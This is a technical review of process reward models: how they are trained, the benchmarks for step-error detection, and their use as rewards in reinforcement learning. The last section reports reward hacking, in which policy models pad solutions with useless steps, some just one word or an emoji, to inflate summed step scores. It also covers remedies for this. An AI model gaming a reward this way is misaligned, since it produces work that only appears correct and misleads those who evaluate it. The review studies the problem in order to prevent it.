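### Training without any labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes uPRM, which a team at EPFL in Switzerland trained without even an answer key. The training signal comes from a language model's next-token probabilities. The team inserts a plus sign after each step assumed to be correct and a minus sign after the assumed first error, then measures the probability the language model assigns to those signs.

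If the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 at the three steps of a solution, the score for a first error at step 2 is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, and the score for no error is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.11. The method uses the logarithms of these products.

Scoring solutions one at a time gave poor results, so the team put about 13 marked solutions into one prompt, where the earlier solutions serve as examples for the later ones. The PRM proposes an error position for each solution, and reinforcement learning rewards it for sets of positions with a high joint score. The joint score could also be high when every solution had the same label, such as an error at the first step, so the team added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of the positions fall at the first step or in the "no error" category.

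The trained PRM scores each solution separately. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary training on the same data with human labels. The solutions came from PRM800K, so uPRM still benefited from OpenAI's effort to collect convincing mistakes.

On the four ProcessBench subsets, uPRM scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8, an average of 48.4. Its base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, averaged 37.2 when it scored each solution separately with plus and minus signs. Sun and colleagues list an average of 52.2 for the same model as a prompted critic with majority voting, so 37.2 is a weak baseline. Training seems to have produced a fast scorer that captures part of the base model's existing ability but does not exceed it.

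The EPFL team says uPRM may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors but is competitive at choosing answers. In the team's best-of-8 test, uPRM averaged 60.1% and an otherwise identical PRM trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. But all ten PRMs in that test, including Math-Shepherd and Qwen's released 7B model, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

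### A few step labels and many final answers

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, keeps some human step labels and adds cheap outcome labels. It treats a solution as being in one of two states after each step: valid, or containing an unresolved error. For each step, the PRM predicts a break probability αₜ, that the step spoils a valid solution, and a repair probability βₜ, that it fixes an invalid one. The probability *g*ₜ of being in the valid state is then

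$$g_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,g_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(1-g_{t-1}), \qquad g_0 = 1$$

In the baker's failed attempt, break probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.05 and repair probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 would give scores of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.14. Human labels train the scores of individual steps, while an outcome label directly trains only the last score. Because the last score depends on all the earlier ones, the outcome label also adjusts the earlier predictions.

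A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 20% of PRM800K, plus three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one, averaged 65.8 on ProcessBench. The same design reached 58.3 with step labels alone and 56.2 with outcome labels alone. A baseline that copied the final outcome label to every step scored only 37.6, so applying the label to the end of the solution worked much better.

The outcome labels were also cleaner than those from ordinary answer matching. They came from AceMath-RM, a public dataset built by ranking solutions with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model and keeping the more reliable ones.

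In the trained model, outcome labels have a limited effect on earlier steps. The influence of one state on the next is 1 − αₜ − βₜ, which had a median of 0.09. At that value, the signal from the final answer shrinks about elevenfold with each step back. Still, blocking the signal from reaching earlier steps lowered the score to 61.8.

### Labels from logic solvers and proof checkers

A program can label a step exactly if the step is written in a formal language. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset this way in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. Their method, FoVer, uses Z3, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, and Isabelle, which checks formal proofs.

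In one of their examples, the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and the task is to show C. A language model writes two steps:

1. From "A implies B" and A, conclude B.
2. From B and "A implies B", conclude C.

The solver tests a step by checking whether its premises and the negation of its conclusion can all be true together. In step 1, the statements "A implies B", A and not-B can't all be true, so the step is valid. In step 2, the statements B, "A implies B" and not-C can all be true, so the step is invalid. C follows from the original premises, but only through "B implies C", which step 2 doesn't use. The solution therefore reaches the right answer through a flawed step, which Monte Carlo labelling would probably accept but the solver always rejects.

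The label is exact because validity has a precise definition here and doesn't depend on how well a model can finish the solution. Labelling needs no language-model calls beyond those that write the solution. But the guarantee covers only the formal text. Half of FoVer's 40,000 steps come from formal proofs about grade-school word problems, and Isabelle can't check whether the formal statement matches the original wording.

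Training on these steps helped with ordinary written mathematics. Kamoi and colleagues report that on ProcessBench, the AUC for separating correct steps from wrong ones rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama 3.1 8B model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC doesn't require a cut-off or the exact location of an error, so these numbers can't be compared with F1 scores. The test compared the trained models only with the same models without the training, so it doesn't show how FoVer ranks against other PRMs.

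The gains in choosing answers were smaller. With seven solutions per problem, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama model and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen model. Kamoi and colleagues left out PRMs that write a critique before scoring because these often need several times as much computation as writing the solution.

Training on labels from formal verification can also make a PRM too strict. In one MATH solution, a step correctly divides 245 by 45 and rounds 5.444… to 5.44, which is harmless because the problem asks for an integer. The Llama model scored this step 1.00 before FoVer training and 0.68 after. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' Lean-based labels seem to have had a similar effect.

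### Labels from planning problems

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) takes its labels from puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, Sokoban and block stacking. A formal language called PDDL describes each puzzle's states and legal moves, and a planning program finds a provably shortest solution. Every move then gets one of five scores:

| Move | Score |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
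| Forces a return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

Templates turn the moves into English. The method produced almost a million labelled steps from about 15,000 problems, using ordinary processors and no language model. The labels are exact, but they measure something other than mathematical correctness, since a legal move can score 0.5 for being wasteful.

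Added to mathematical data in roughly equal amounts, the planning data helped most where the original labels were weak:

| Training data | ProcessBench F1 | With planning data |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 |
| PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, already trained | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| None | – | 18.4 |

The Math-Shepherd model had been very lenient. Adding planning data raised the share of faulty OlympiadBench solutions in which it found the first error from 7.3% to 19.2%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from 95.9% to 81.1%. With PRM800K, nearly all the improvement came from GSM8K and MATH, and the Omni-MATH score fell from 53.2 to 51.6. No control experiment added the same number of other examples, so some of the gain may come from more varied training rather than from planning.

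The PRM800K model's starting score of 60.6 is higher than the 56.5 of Qwen's version. The planning researchers trained their model to predict a number, so they could keep PRM800K's neutral label as a middle value instead of counting it as correct. This change added only 1.6 points in a closer comparison that used a Llama base model and the same training set-up.

On PRMBench, the model trained only on the planning data scored 61.4, compared with 54.0 for the model trained only on Math-Shepherd, although it was 12 points behind that model on ProcessBench. PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors, and models trained on the planning labels learn to penalise wasted moves. In the non-redundancy category, the planning-only model scored 59.1, while Qwen's much stronger 7B PRM scored 49.0. The planning data also raised the PRMScore of Qwen's PRM from 65.5 to 67.5.

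### Choosing what to label

Some developers keep an LLM judge or Monte Carlo labels but spend less on them. Duan and colleagues call their method ActPRM. They give one PRM up to 32 scoring heads, each with different starting weights, and let the heads' predictions decide which solutions go to the judge. A solution qualifies if either of two things happens at any step up to the first predicted error:

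- the average prediction is less than 95% confident in either direction, or
- the standard deviation across the heads is above 0.005.

An average score of 0.80 meets the first condition. An average of 0.97 doesn't, but the solution still goes to the judge if the heads disagree enough. The PRM trains only on the solutions the judge labels, so this approach never corrects a mistake on which all the heads confidently agree.

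In a test on 100,000 solutions, ActPRM scored 67.3 on ProcessBench with half the solutions labelled, the same score as with all of them labelled. Labelling the same number of solutions chosen at random gave a score 3.3 points lower. Duan and colleagues chose the two thresholds by comparing ProcessBench scores, which may inflate the result a little, but most of the other settings they tried also beat random selection.

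They kept about 60% of the larger pool for their final model, which scored 75.0. They estimate that its labels cost a fifth as much as those of Tan and colleagues, whose judge-only PRM scored 74.3. On PRMBench, ActPRM scored 65.5, the same as Qwen's 7B PRM.

Ding and colleagues' method, SCAN, corrects Monte Carlo labels for the completer's ability, and they report that it uses 6% of the usual labelling compute. It saves compute by sampling continuations only for solutions with wrong answers, because solutions with right answers contain few errors when the completer usually solves the problem. SCAN trains on every solution it labels this way, whereas Qwen's consensus filter discarded half or more.

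The paper reports a best score of 59.1, which it describes as an improvement of 39.2 points from 19.9. The 19.9 matches the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a prompted critic, before any PRM training. A PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels would be a fairer baseline. Qwen's PRMs of this kind, with the same base model, scored between 28.9 and 40.2, so the denoising probably adds 20 to 30 points.

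### Label quality and quantity

| Model | Training signal | Base model | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning data only | Exact planning labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.4 |
| EurusPRM, Stage 2 | Final answers | – | 31.3 |
| uPRM | None | Qwen2.5-14B | 48.4 |
| FreePRM | Final answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.0 |
| SCAN, 101,000 examples | Corrected Monte Carlo labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.8 |
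| SCAN, 197,000 examples | Corrected Monte Carlo labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.1 |
| PRM800K and planning data | Human and exact planning labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.9 |
| Reasoning state propagation | 20% of PRM800K, final answers | Qwen3-4B | 65.8 |
| ActPRM | LLM judge | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | **75.0** |

Adding more noisy labels does little to help a model find errors, as Qwen's failed first attempt with Monte Carlo labels suggested. With reasoning state propagation, increasing the number of outcome-labelled solutions from one to nine per step-labelled solution improved beam search but barely changed the ProcessBench score. FreePRM improved far more by changing how it computes the loss on doubtful labels than Qwen did by collecting more of them.

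The number of labels still matters when they are reliable. ActPRM scored 68.0 after the judge had labelled about 62,000 solutions and 75.0 after it had labelled more than 600,000 further ones. That is a modest gain for ten times the labels, but later points are usually the hardest to gain. Adding more of FoVer's exact labels stopped helping much sooner. For choosing answers, 10,000 steps worked about as well as 40,000, perhaps because simple logic and grade-school proofs offer less variety.

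Step labels have to be accurate and also come from the right kind of text. The planning labels are error-free by their own definition, yet a model trained only on them did worse on ProcessBench than one trained on Math-Shepherd's noisy labels for real mathematics. The best score in the table came from a strong reasoning model's labels for ordinary written solutions. Those labels are less exact than a solver's, but the solutions are much closer to what the PRM has to check.

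## Step-error tests on harder mathematics and in other fields

Developers still report ProcessBench and PRMBench scores for new PRMs, often comparing them with general models from 2024. *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, November 2026) trained a PRM from final answers alone and compared it with GPT-4o, which scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, about two points higher than the PRM. Newer general models score around 80, and researchers have built harder tests for them.

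### Scores on the two main benchmarks in 2026

The ProcessBench scores for the newer general models come from *LSR-Ben*, the 2026 benchmark for logic and science. These models all reasoned at length before answering. A dash marks a missing score.

| System | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| **Models trained to judge steps** | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | **78.3** | 68.2 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | – |
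| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | **74.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| **General models** | | |
| o1-mini (2024) | **87.9** | 68.8 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | – |

Qwen's 72B model from January 2025 still has the highest ProcessBench score of the PRMs in the table. A model that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored higher, at 83.0.

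ProcessBench still separates weak models from strong ones but does not distinguish among the strongest. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score from 72.7 to 80.1, a larger difference than the 4.3 points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-flash. It also raised Qwen3-4B's score from 54.1 to 73.6, level with Qwen's dedicated 7B PRM.

PRMBench leaves models more room to improve, with human volunteers scoring 83.8. GPRM-14B, which reads the whole solution before judging each step, leads Qwen's 72B PRM by 6.4 points. Part of that lead may come from familiarity with similar material, because Zhang and colleagues trained GPRM on solutions with planted errors and on difficult cases from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions.

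A higher PRMScore doesn't always mean better detection of false statements. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that further training raised the PRMScore of Qwen's 7B PRM from 65.5 to 67.3. The PRM mostly became better at flagging redundant and circular steps, which raised its simplicity average from 52.1 to 57.8, while its soundness average slipped from 71.0 to 70.7.

### Hard2Verify: proofs by frontier models

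In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released Hard2Verify, which tests verifiers on solutions written by newer models. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions and shortlists, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote an exam-style proof for every problem. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. About 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended questions, a far larger share than in ProcessBench.

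The labelling took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution was graded once and reviewed three times. Grading took 90 minutes on average, and review took 63. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software, including language models.

They marked 780 steps (42%) as wrong. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were fully correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

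The annotators also rejected steps that lacked enough support. In a solution to an IMO shortlist problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but had proved it at only one point. The annotators marked the step wrong, while a 36-billion-parameter open model from ByteDance accepted it.

Hard2Verify has three tasks: find the first error, accept or reject the whole solution, and judge every step. It scores all three with the same kind of F1 as ProcessBench.

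| Model | ProcessBench | First error | Whole solution | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | – | **69.7** | **89.5** | **85.8** |
| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | – | 60.6 | 83.7 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 52.5 | 85.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 39.3 | 73.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 | 46.9 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 | 28.2 | 18.4 |
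| **PRMs** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 64.9 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 57.6 | 42.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 26.0 | 41.5 | 60.3 |
| Skywork 7B | 42.1 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 34.1 |

Qwen's 72B PRM scored 41 points lower on Hard2Verify than on the same task in ProcessBench. General models without long reasoning did no better. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge used to check the PRM's training data, dropped 45 points, so the PRM stayed ahead of it. The PRMs were far behind the best reasoning models.

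The PRM often rejected a faulty solution by flagging the wrong step. It rejected 78% of faulty solutions but correctly identified the first error in only 28%, or about 36% of those it rejected. When GPT-5 judged every step in turn, it correctly identified the first error in about 72% of the faulty solutions it rejected.

The scores for judging every step are less fair to the Qwen PRMs. Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier error, and the general models get this rule in their prompt. The PRMs get no such instructions, and Qwen trained them only on steps up to the first error. That may be why the 72B model flagged only 22% of all wrong steps while rejecting most faulty solutions.

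The PRM scores also rest on fewer cases. The published PRM percentages are consistent with a test on 90 to 100 solutions, of which 17 or 18 were correct, while the general models' percentages are consistent with a test on all 200. The team tuned a cut-off for each PRM and may have used the remaining solutions for that. GPT-5's lead is too large for this to matter, but a gap of a few points between two PRMs is little evidence that one is better.

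On the task of finding the first error, a guesser that answered "no error" half the time and otherwise picked one of about nine steps at random would score about 10. Pandit and colleagues put random guessing at 50, which is too high, and so describe the Qwen PRMs as far below random guessing.

More reasoning helped the general models. gpt-oss-120B's step-by-step score rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped.

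The team also reports that the three frontier models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weak evidence, because a verifier that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the solver. A model can therefore score higher at verifying than at solving by catching just a few errors without raising many false alarms.

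Newer general models are also better at judging whether a proof is correct than at finding its error. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), models only had to accept or reject a proof, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a balanced F1 of 65.1 when its explanation and the location of the error also had to match the experts' judgment. This stricter scoring lowered models' scores by 9.0 points on average.

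The best prompt is still uncertain. On Hard2Verify, asking models to judge every step, instead of only locating the first error, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered the ByteDance model's from 45.2 to 33.6. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that a step-by-step prompt did worst, possibly because models missed how one part of a proof resolved an apparent problem in another.

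### Errors in planning and gathering facts

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the six kinds of reasoning in which they occur: restating a problem, breaking it into parts, gathering relevant facts, deducing, checking, and combining results. GPT-4o planted errors of 20 types in correct solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the faulty solutions, leaving 2,995. Three volunteers reviewed a 10% sample and agreed with Gemini's filtering 93.3% of the time.

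In one example, the solution's plan for a differential equation leaves out the step that would determine the constant C. The PRM flags a later deduction but not the faulty plan that led to it.

Qwen's PRM had the highest overall score of the PRMs, 68.0, but the general models did better on most error types. On errors that involved gathering inaccurate facts, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77.3 and Qwen's 7B PRM scored 57.5.

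The older PRMs ranked very differently on Socratic-PRMBench than on PRMBench. Skywork's 7B model fell from 65.1 to 43.6 overall, while Math-Shepherd, last on PRMBench, led all the PRMs on errors in checking. The labels may explain some of this, because on average about 60% of the steps from the first error onwards count as wrong in Socratic-PRMBench, compared with about a third in PRMBench. That suits a model like Math-Shepherd, which seems to keep giving low scores after an error. The choice of cut-off could have mattered as much for Skywork, as it apparently did on PRMBench.

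### Science, logic and images

*LSR-Ben* gives the most direct evidence on whether mathematical PRMs work in other subjects. It has 3,595 solutions by 15 language models, covering four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Human annotators marked the first error and its type. The general models in this table reasoned at length before answering:

| Model | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average | Difference |
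|---|---|---|---|
| **PRMs** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | **37.4** | −40.9 |
| VersaPRM 8B | 51.5 | 34.1 | −17.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 | −49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 | −47.0 |
| **General models** | | | |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | **64.4** | −20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 | −21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 45.4 | −31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 32.5 | −41.1 |

Mathematical PRMs generalise poorly to these subjects, but mathematical training isn't the only cause. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, lost as many points as Qwen's 72B PRM. LSR-Ben's solutions are also longer, averaging 13.7 steps compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, so every model has more chances to name the wrong step.

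VersaPRM gives better evidence that the training data matter. It was trained on several subjects, and it beat Qwen's 7B PRM by 7.6 points on LSR-Ben, although it scored 22 points lower on ProcessBench. On abductive reasoning (inferring a likely cause), VersaPRM scored 40.0, compared with 3.9 for Qwen's 7B PRM and 8.5 for Qwen's 72B PRM.

The mathematical PRMs seem to lack subject knowledge in particular. In faulty solutions, the four best PRMs missed the marked error 52.7% of the time on average, and 67.2% of the time when the error involved outside knowledge. The four best general models missed only 26.6% of all errors, but they more often flagged an earlier, correct step (28.6%, against 22.7% for the PRMs).

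In medicine, *MedPRMBench* reports a similar gap among general models used as critics. GPT-5.4 had a PRMScore of 75.4, while the two groups of open models averaged 53.8 and 54.8.

*VisualPRM* (2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, which has 26,950 step labels on 2,866 solutions to problems that include images. The benchmark uses macro F1, which, like PRMScore, gives equal weight to correct and wrong steps.

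VisualPRM-8B scored 62.2 after training on 400,000 examples. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 69.2 for a model that reasons before it judges, trained on about 45,000 examples. Both teams trained their models on images, so these scores don't show whether a text-only mathematical PRM would transfer.

### Tool-using agents

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a search engine or a command line. It contains 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, with human labels for 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it helps, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little progress, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. A failed attempt to open a valid web page, for example, gets 0.

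Two annotators separately labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see three language models' suggested labels, which might have swayed them. A different group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, so the suggestions probably had little influence.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 general models but no dedicated PRMs. The best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with extended reasoning, matched 81.6% of the step labels and located the first error in 65.8% of runs. The second figure is plain accuracy, so it also counts runs where the model correctly found no error. Both Gemini and the strongest small open model called too many steps correct and had particular trouble recognising neutral ones.

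Locating a failure can be much harder in longer runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the exact failing step in 21.9% of software-engineering runs and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Its F1 for detecting whether a run had failed was 69.9.

GPRM provides some evidence that training on mathematical errors can help a model find errors in agent runs. On Agent Error Bench, another test of this, the 14-billion-parameter version found the earliest error in 54.0% of cases without training on agent tasks. GPT-4.1 found it in 28.0% of cases with a direct prompt and 45.0% with a purpose-built debugging method, but GPT-4.1 is an old baseline. GPRM also writes out an analysis and can read the rest of the run, so its result may not carry over to PRMs that only output a number.

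### When a later step repairs an error

An agent, or a model reasoning at length, may notice its own mistake and correct it. Suppose the policy model does this in the baker's problem. Hard2Verify and AgentProcessBench would label the steps much the same way, although the second was not designed for mathematics:

| Step | Hard2Verify | AgentProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 15 = 60 rolls | Correct | +1 |
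| 2. 60 − 24 = 46 rolls left | Wrong | −1 |
| 3. 46 ÷ 2 = 23 bags | Wrong | −1 |
| 4. "46 + 24 is 70, not 60, so 36 are left" | Probably correct | +1 |
| 5. 36 ÷ 2 = 18 bags | Probably correct | +1 |
| **Whole attempt** | **Wrong** | **Successful** |

Both benchmarks extend the penalty for step 2 to step 3. AgentProcessBench explicitly ends the penalty when the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask, and the correction earns +1. Hard2Verify judges each step by what it relies on, so it should not penalize step 4 for the earlier error, because that step goes back to the correct total of 60. But Hard2Verify rejects any solution with a wrong step, even if the final argument is sound, whereas an agent's run in AgentProcessBench can succeed despite an error. In the successful runs, 4% to 14% of steps were wrong, depending on the source of the tasks.

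ProcessBench doesn't score anything after the wrong subtraction, so it treats this attempt the same as one that ends at 23 bags. Even a PRM designed to recognise repairs doesn't score higher for recognising one. The model in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* predicts a repair probability for each step, but its ProcessBench answer is the first step with a score below 0.5, whatever the later scores are.

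How to score an attempt that corrects its own mistake depends on the use. A finished proof should contain no false steps, so it makes sense to reject the whole attempt. When the goal is to choose a final answer, a corrected mistake is harmless, but ranking solutions by their lowest step score would still penalise it. An agent's correction may come too late, because some actions, such as emailing the wrong customer, can't be undone.

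Fan and colleagues tested whether counting an earlier error against later steps helps a judge choose among eight attempts at a task. When judges were told to assess each step independently instead, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning. The percentages fit a test of only 53 tasks, so these changes amount to seven fewer, three fewer and two more tasks solved.

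Some steps look wrong until later steps show their purpose. For example, a model may try an unpromising substitution that turns out to be the key to the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that their model named the wrong step as the first error in 37.6% of cases when it could not see later steps, and in 15.7% when it could. They attribute the difference largely to such steps. However, seeing the rest of the solution could also lead a model to excuse a flawed step because the final answer is right.

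## Open process reward models as rewards in training

In best-of-N, a PRM only ranks solutions that the policy model has already written, but in reinforcement learning its scores also change the policy model, which then has thousands of chances to produce text that the PRM overrates.

### How step scores enter training

In reinforcement learning, the policy model writes several solutions to each problem, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring text more likely. The usual algorithms compute an advantage for each token, which measures how much the reward from that token onward exceeds a baseline, such as the average for other solutions to the same problem.

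If the only reward is for a right answer, every token in a solution gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm GRPO, also describes a version for step scores. It pools the PRM's scores for all steps of all solutions to a problem, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is then the sum of these normalised scores from its own step to the end:

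$$A_t = \sum_{j \,\ge\, \text{step}(t)} \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here *R* is the pool of step scores.

A sum depends on how many terms it has. These are invented scores for two attempts at the baker's problem, before normalisation:

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Sum, plus 1 for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in three steps | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 | 2.90 | 3.90 |
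| Eight true but useless steps, then 60 − 24 = 46 | 0.95 eight times, 0.04 | **7.64** | **7.64** |

The second attempt never reaches an answer, yet it receives almost twice as much reward as the correct solution. Subtracting the mean only partly helps, because steps above the mean still raise the total and steps below it lower it. The policy model can therefore increase its reward by adding easy steps or by stopping before the hard ones.

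In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, adding step scores from a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels to the reward for correct answers. The model became less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers, and its solutions grew much longer. On a problem asking for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which the PRM scored above 0.9, and later steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. The response received a total reward of 146.42, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

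They also tried adding an ORM's score, which made little difference. They suggest this is because an ORM only estimates whether the answer is right, which the answer check already determines.

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero, so steps scoring above the threshold get no reward and those below it get a penalty. "Delta" rewards the difference between neighbouring scores, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps. Both made training more stable. However, Clip can favour responses with too few steps, because an empty response gets no step penalty and only the answer check counts against it.

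### Math-Shepherd's early gains

In 2023, Wang and colleagues had already used Math-Shepherd's PRM as a training reward. Their algorithm was PPO, an older method that limits how much each update can change the policy model. These are the accuracies of two policy models, in percent:

| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Llama 2 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 77.9 | 28.6 | 66.6 | 19.2 |
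| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0 | 29.9 | 68.5 | 19.9 |
| PPO with an ORM | 81.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| PPO with the PRM | **84.1** | **33.0** | **73.2** | **21.6** |

For Mistral-7B, more than half of the improvement came from PPO with the ORM, and the step scores added 2.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. Wang and colleagues did not compare their PRM with a PPO run that used answer checks as the reward. Gao and colleagues later made that comparison, and their PRM did worse. Wang and colleagues also limited sequences to 512 tokens, which may have left the policy model little room to add useless steps.

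### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

Math-Shepherd's lead author also co-wrote *DeepSeek-R1*, the January 2025 report that turned many developers away from PRMs. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a right answer and one for the required format. For programming problems, a test suite checked the answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any step labels.

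The report lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

1. Developers have trouble defining a single step in general reasoning.
2. Judging whether a step is correct is difficult. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

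A year earlier, DeepSeek had tried retraining its reward model on the policy model's latest solutions, mixed with 10% older data, as *DeepSeekMath* describes.

DeepSeek published no measurements from its failed attempts with PRMs, so outsiders can't tell which PRMs it tried or how they failed. It also says the failures don't rule out the approach, and that PRMs are good at ranking solutions and guiding search. The word "inevitably" therefore goes further than the evidence in the report. R1-Zero was the stronger argument because it showed that a developer with an answer key could train an excellent reasoning model without a PRM. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) says interest in process rewards declined once such strong baselines existed.

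DeepSeek still used learned rewards to make R1 helpful and safe, since no program can check those qualities. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, having found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### PURE and the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing of scores for much of the hacking. Their method, PURE, appeared in April 2025 and values a solution by its lowest step score. Training maximises

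$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\right]$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its return. Later steps get 0, because they didn't contribute to the worst step. In the baker's problem, the padded attempt is now worth 0.04 and the correct solution 0.95. The eight useless steps get no reward.

PURE gets this effect by reweighting the scores before ordinary training code adds them up:

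$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

With the team's setting of *T* = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. They add up to 0.202, almost exactly the lowest original score.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K, which scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, one point above Qwen's PRM800K model. It then trained three Qwen base models on about 8,000 MATH problems. Each model had one run with the PRM's scores alone, one with answer checks alone, and one with PRM scores on every problem plus answer checks on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five competition-level benchmarks:

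| Base model | Before | PRM only | Answer checks only | PRM and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | **47.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | **53.3** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | **43.3** |

The PRM alone did about as well as the answer checks, although it gave the policy model no information from an answer key. Runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH. But the team reports the best saved version of each model, so the results don't show what happened later in some runs.

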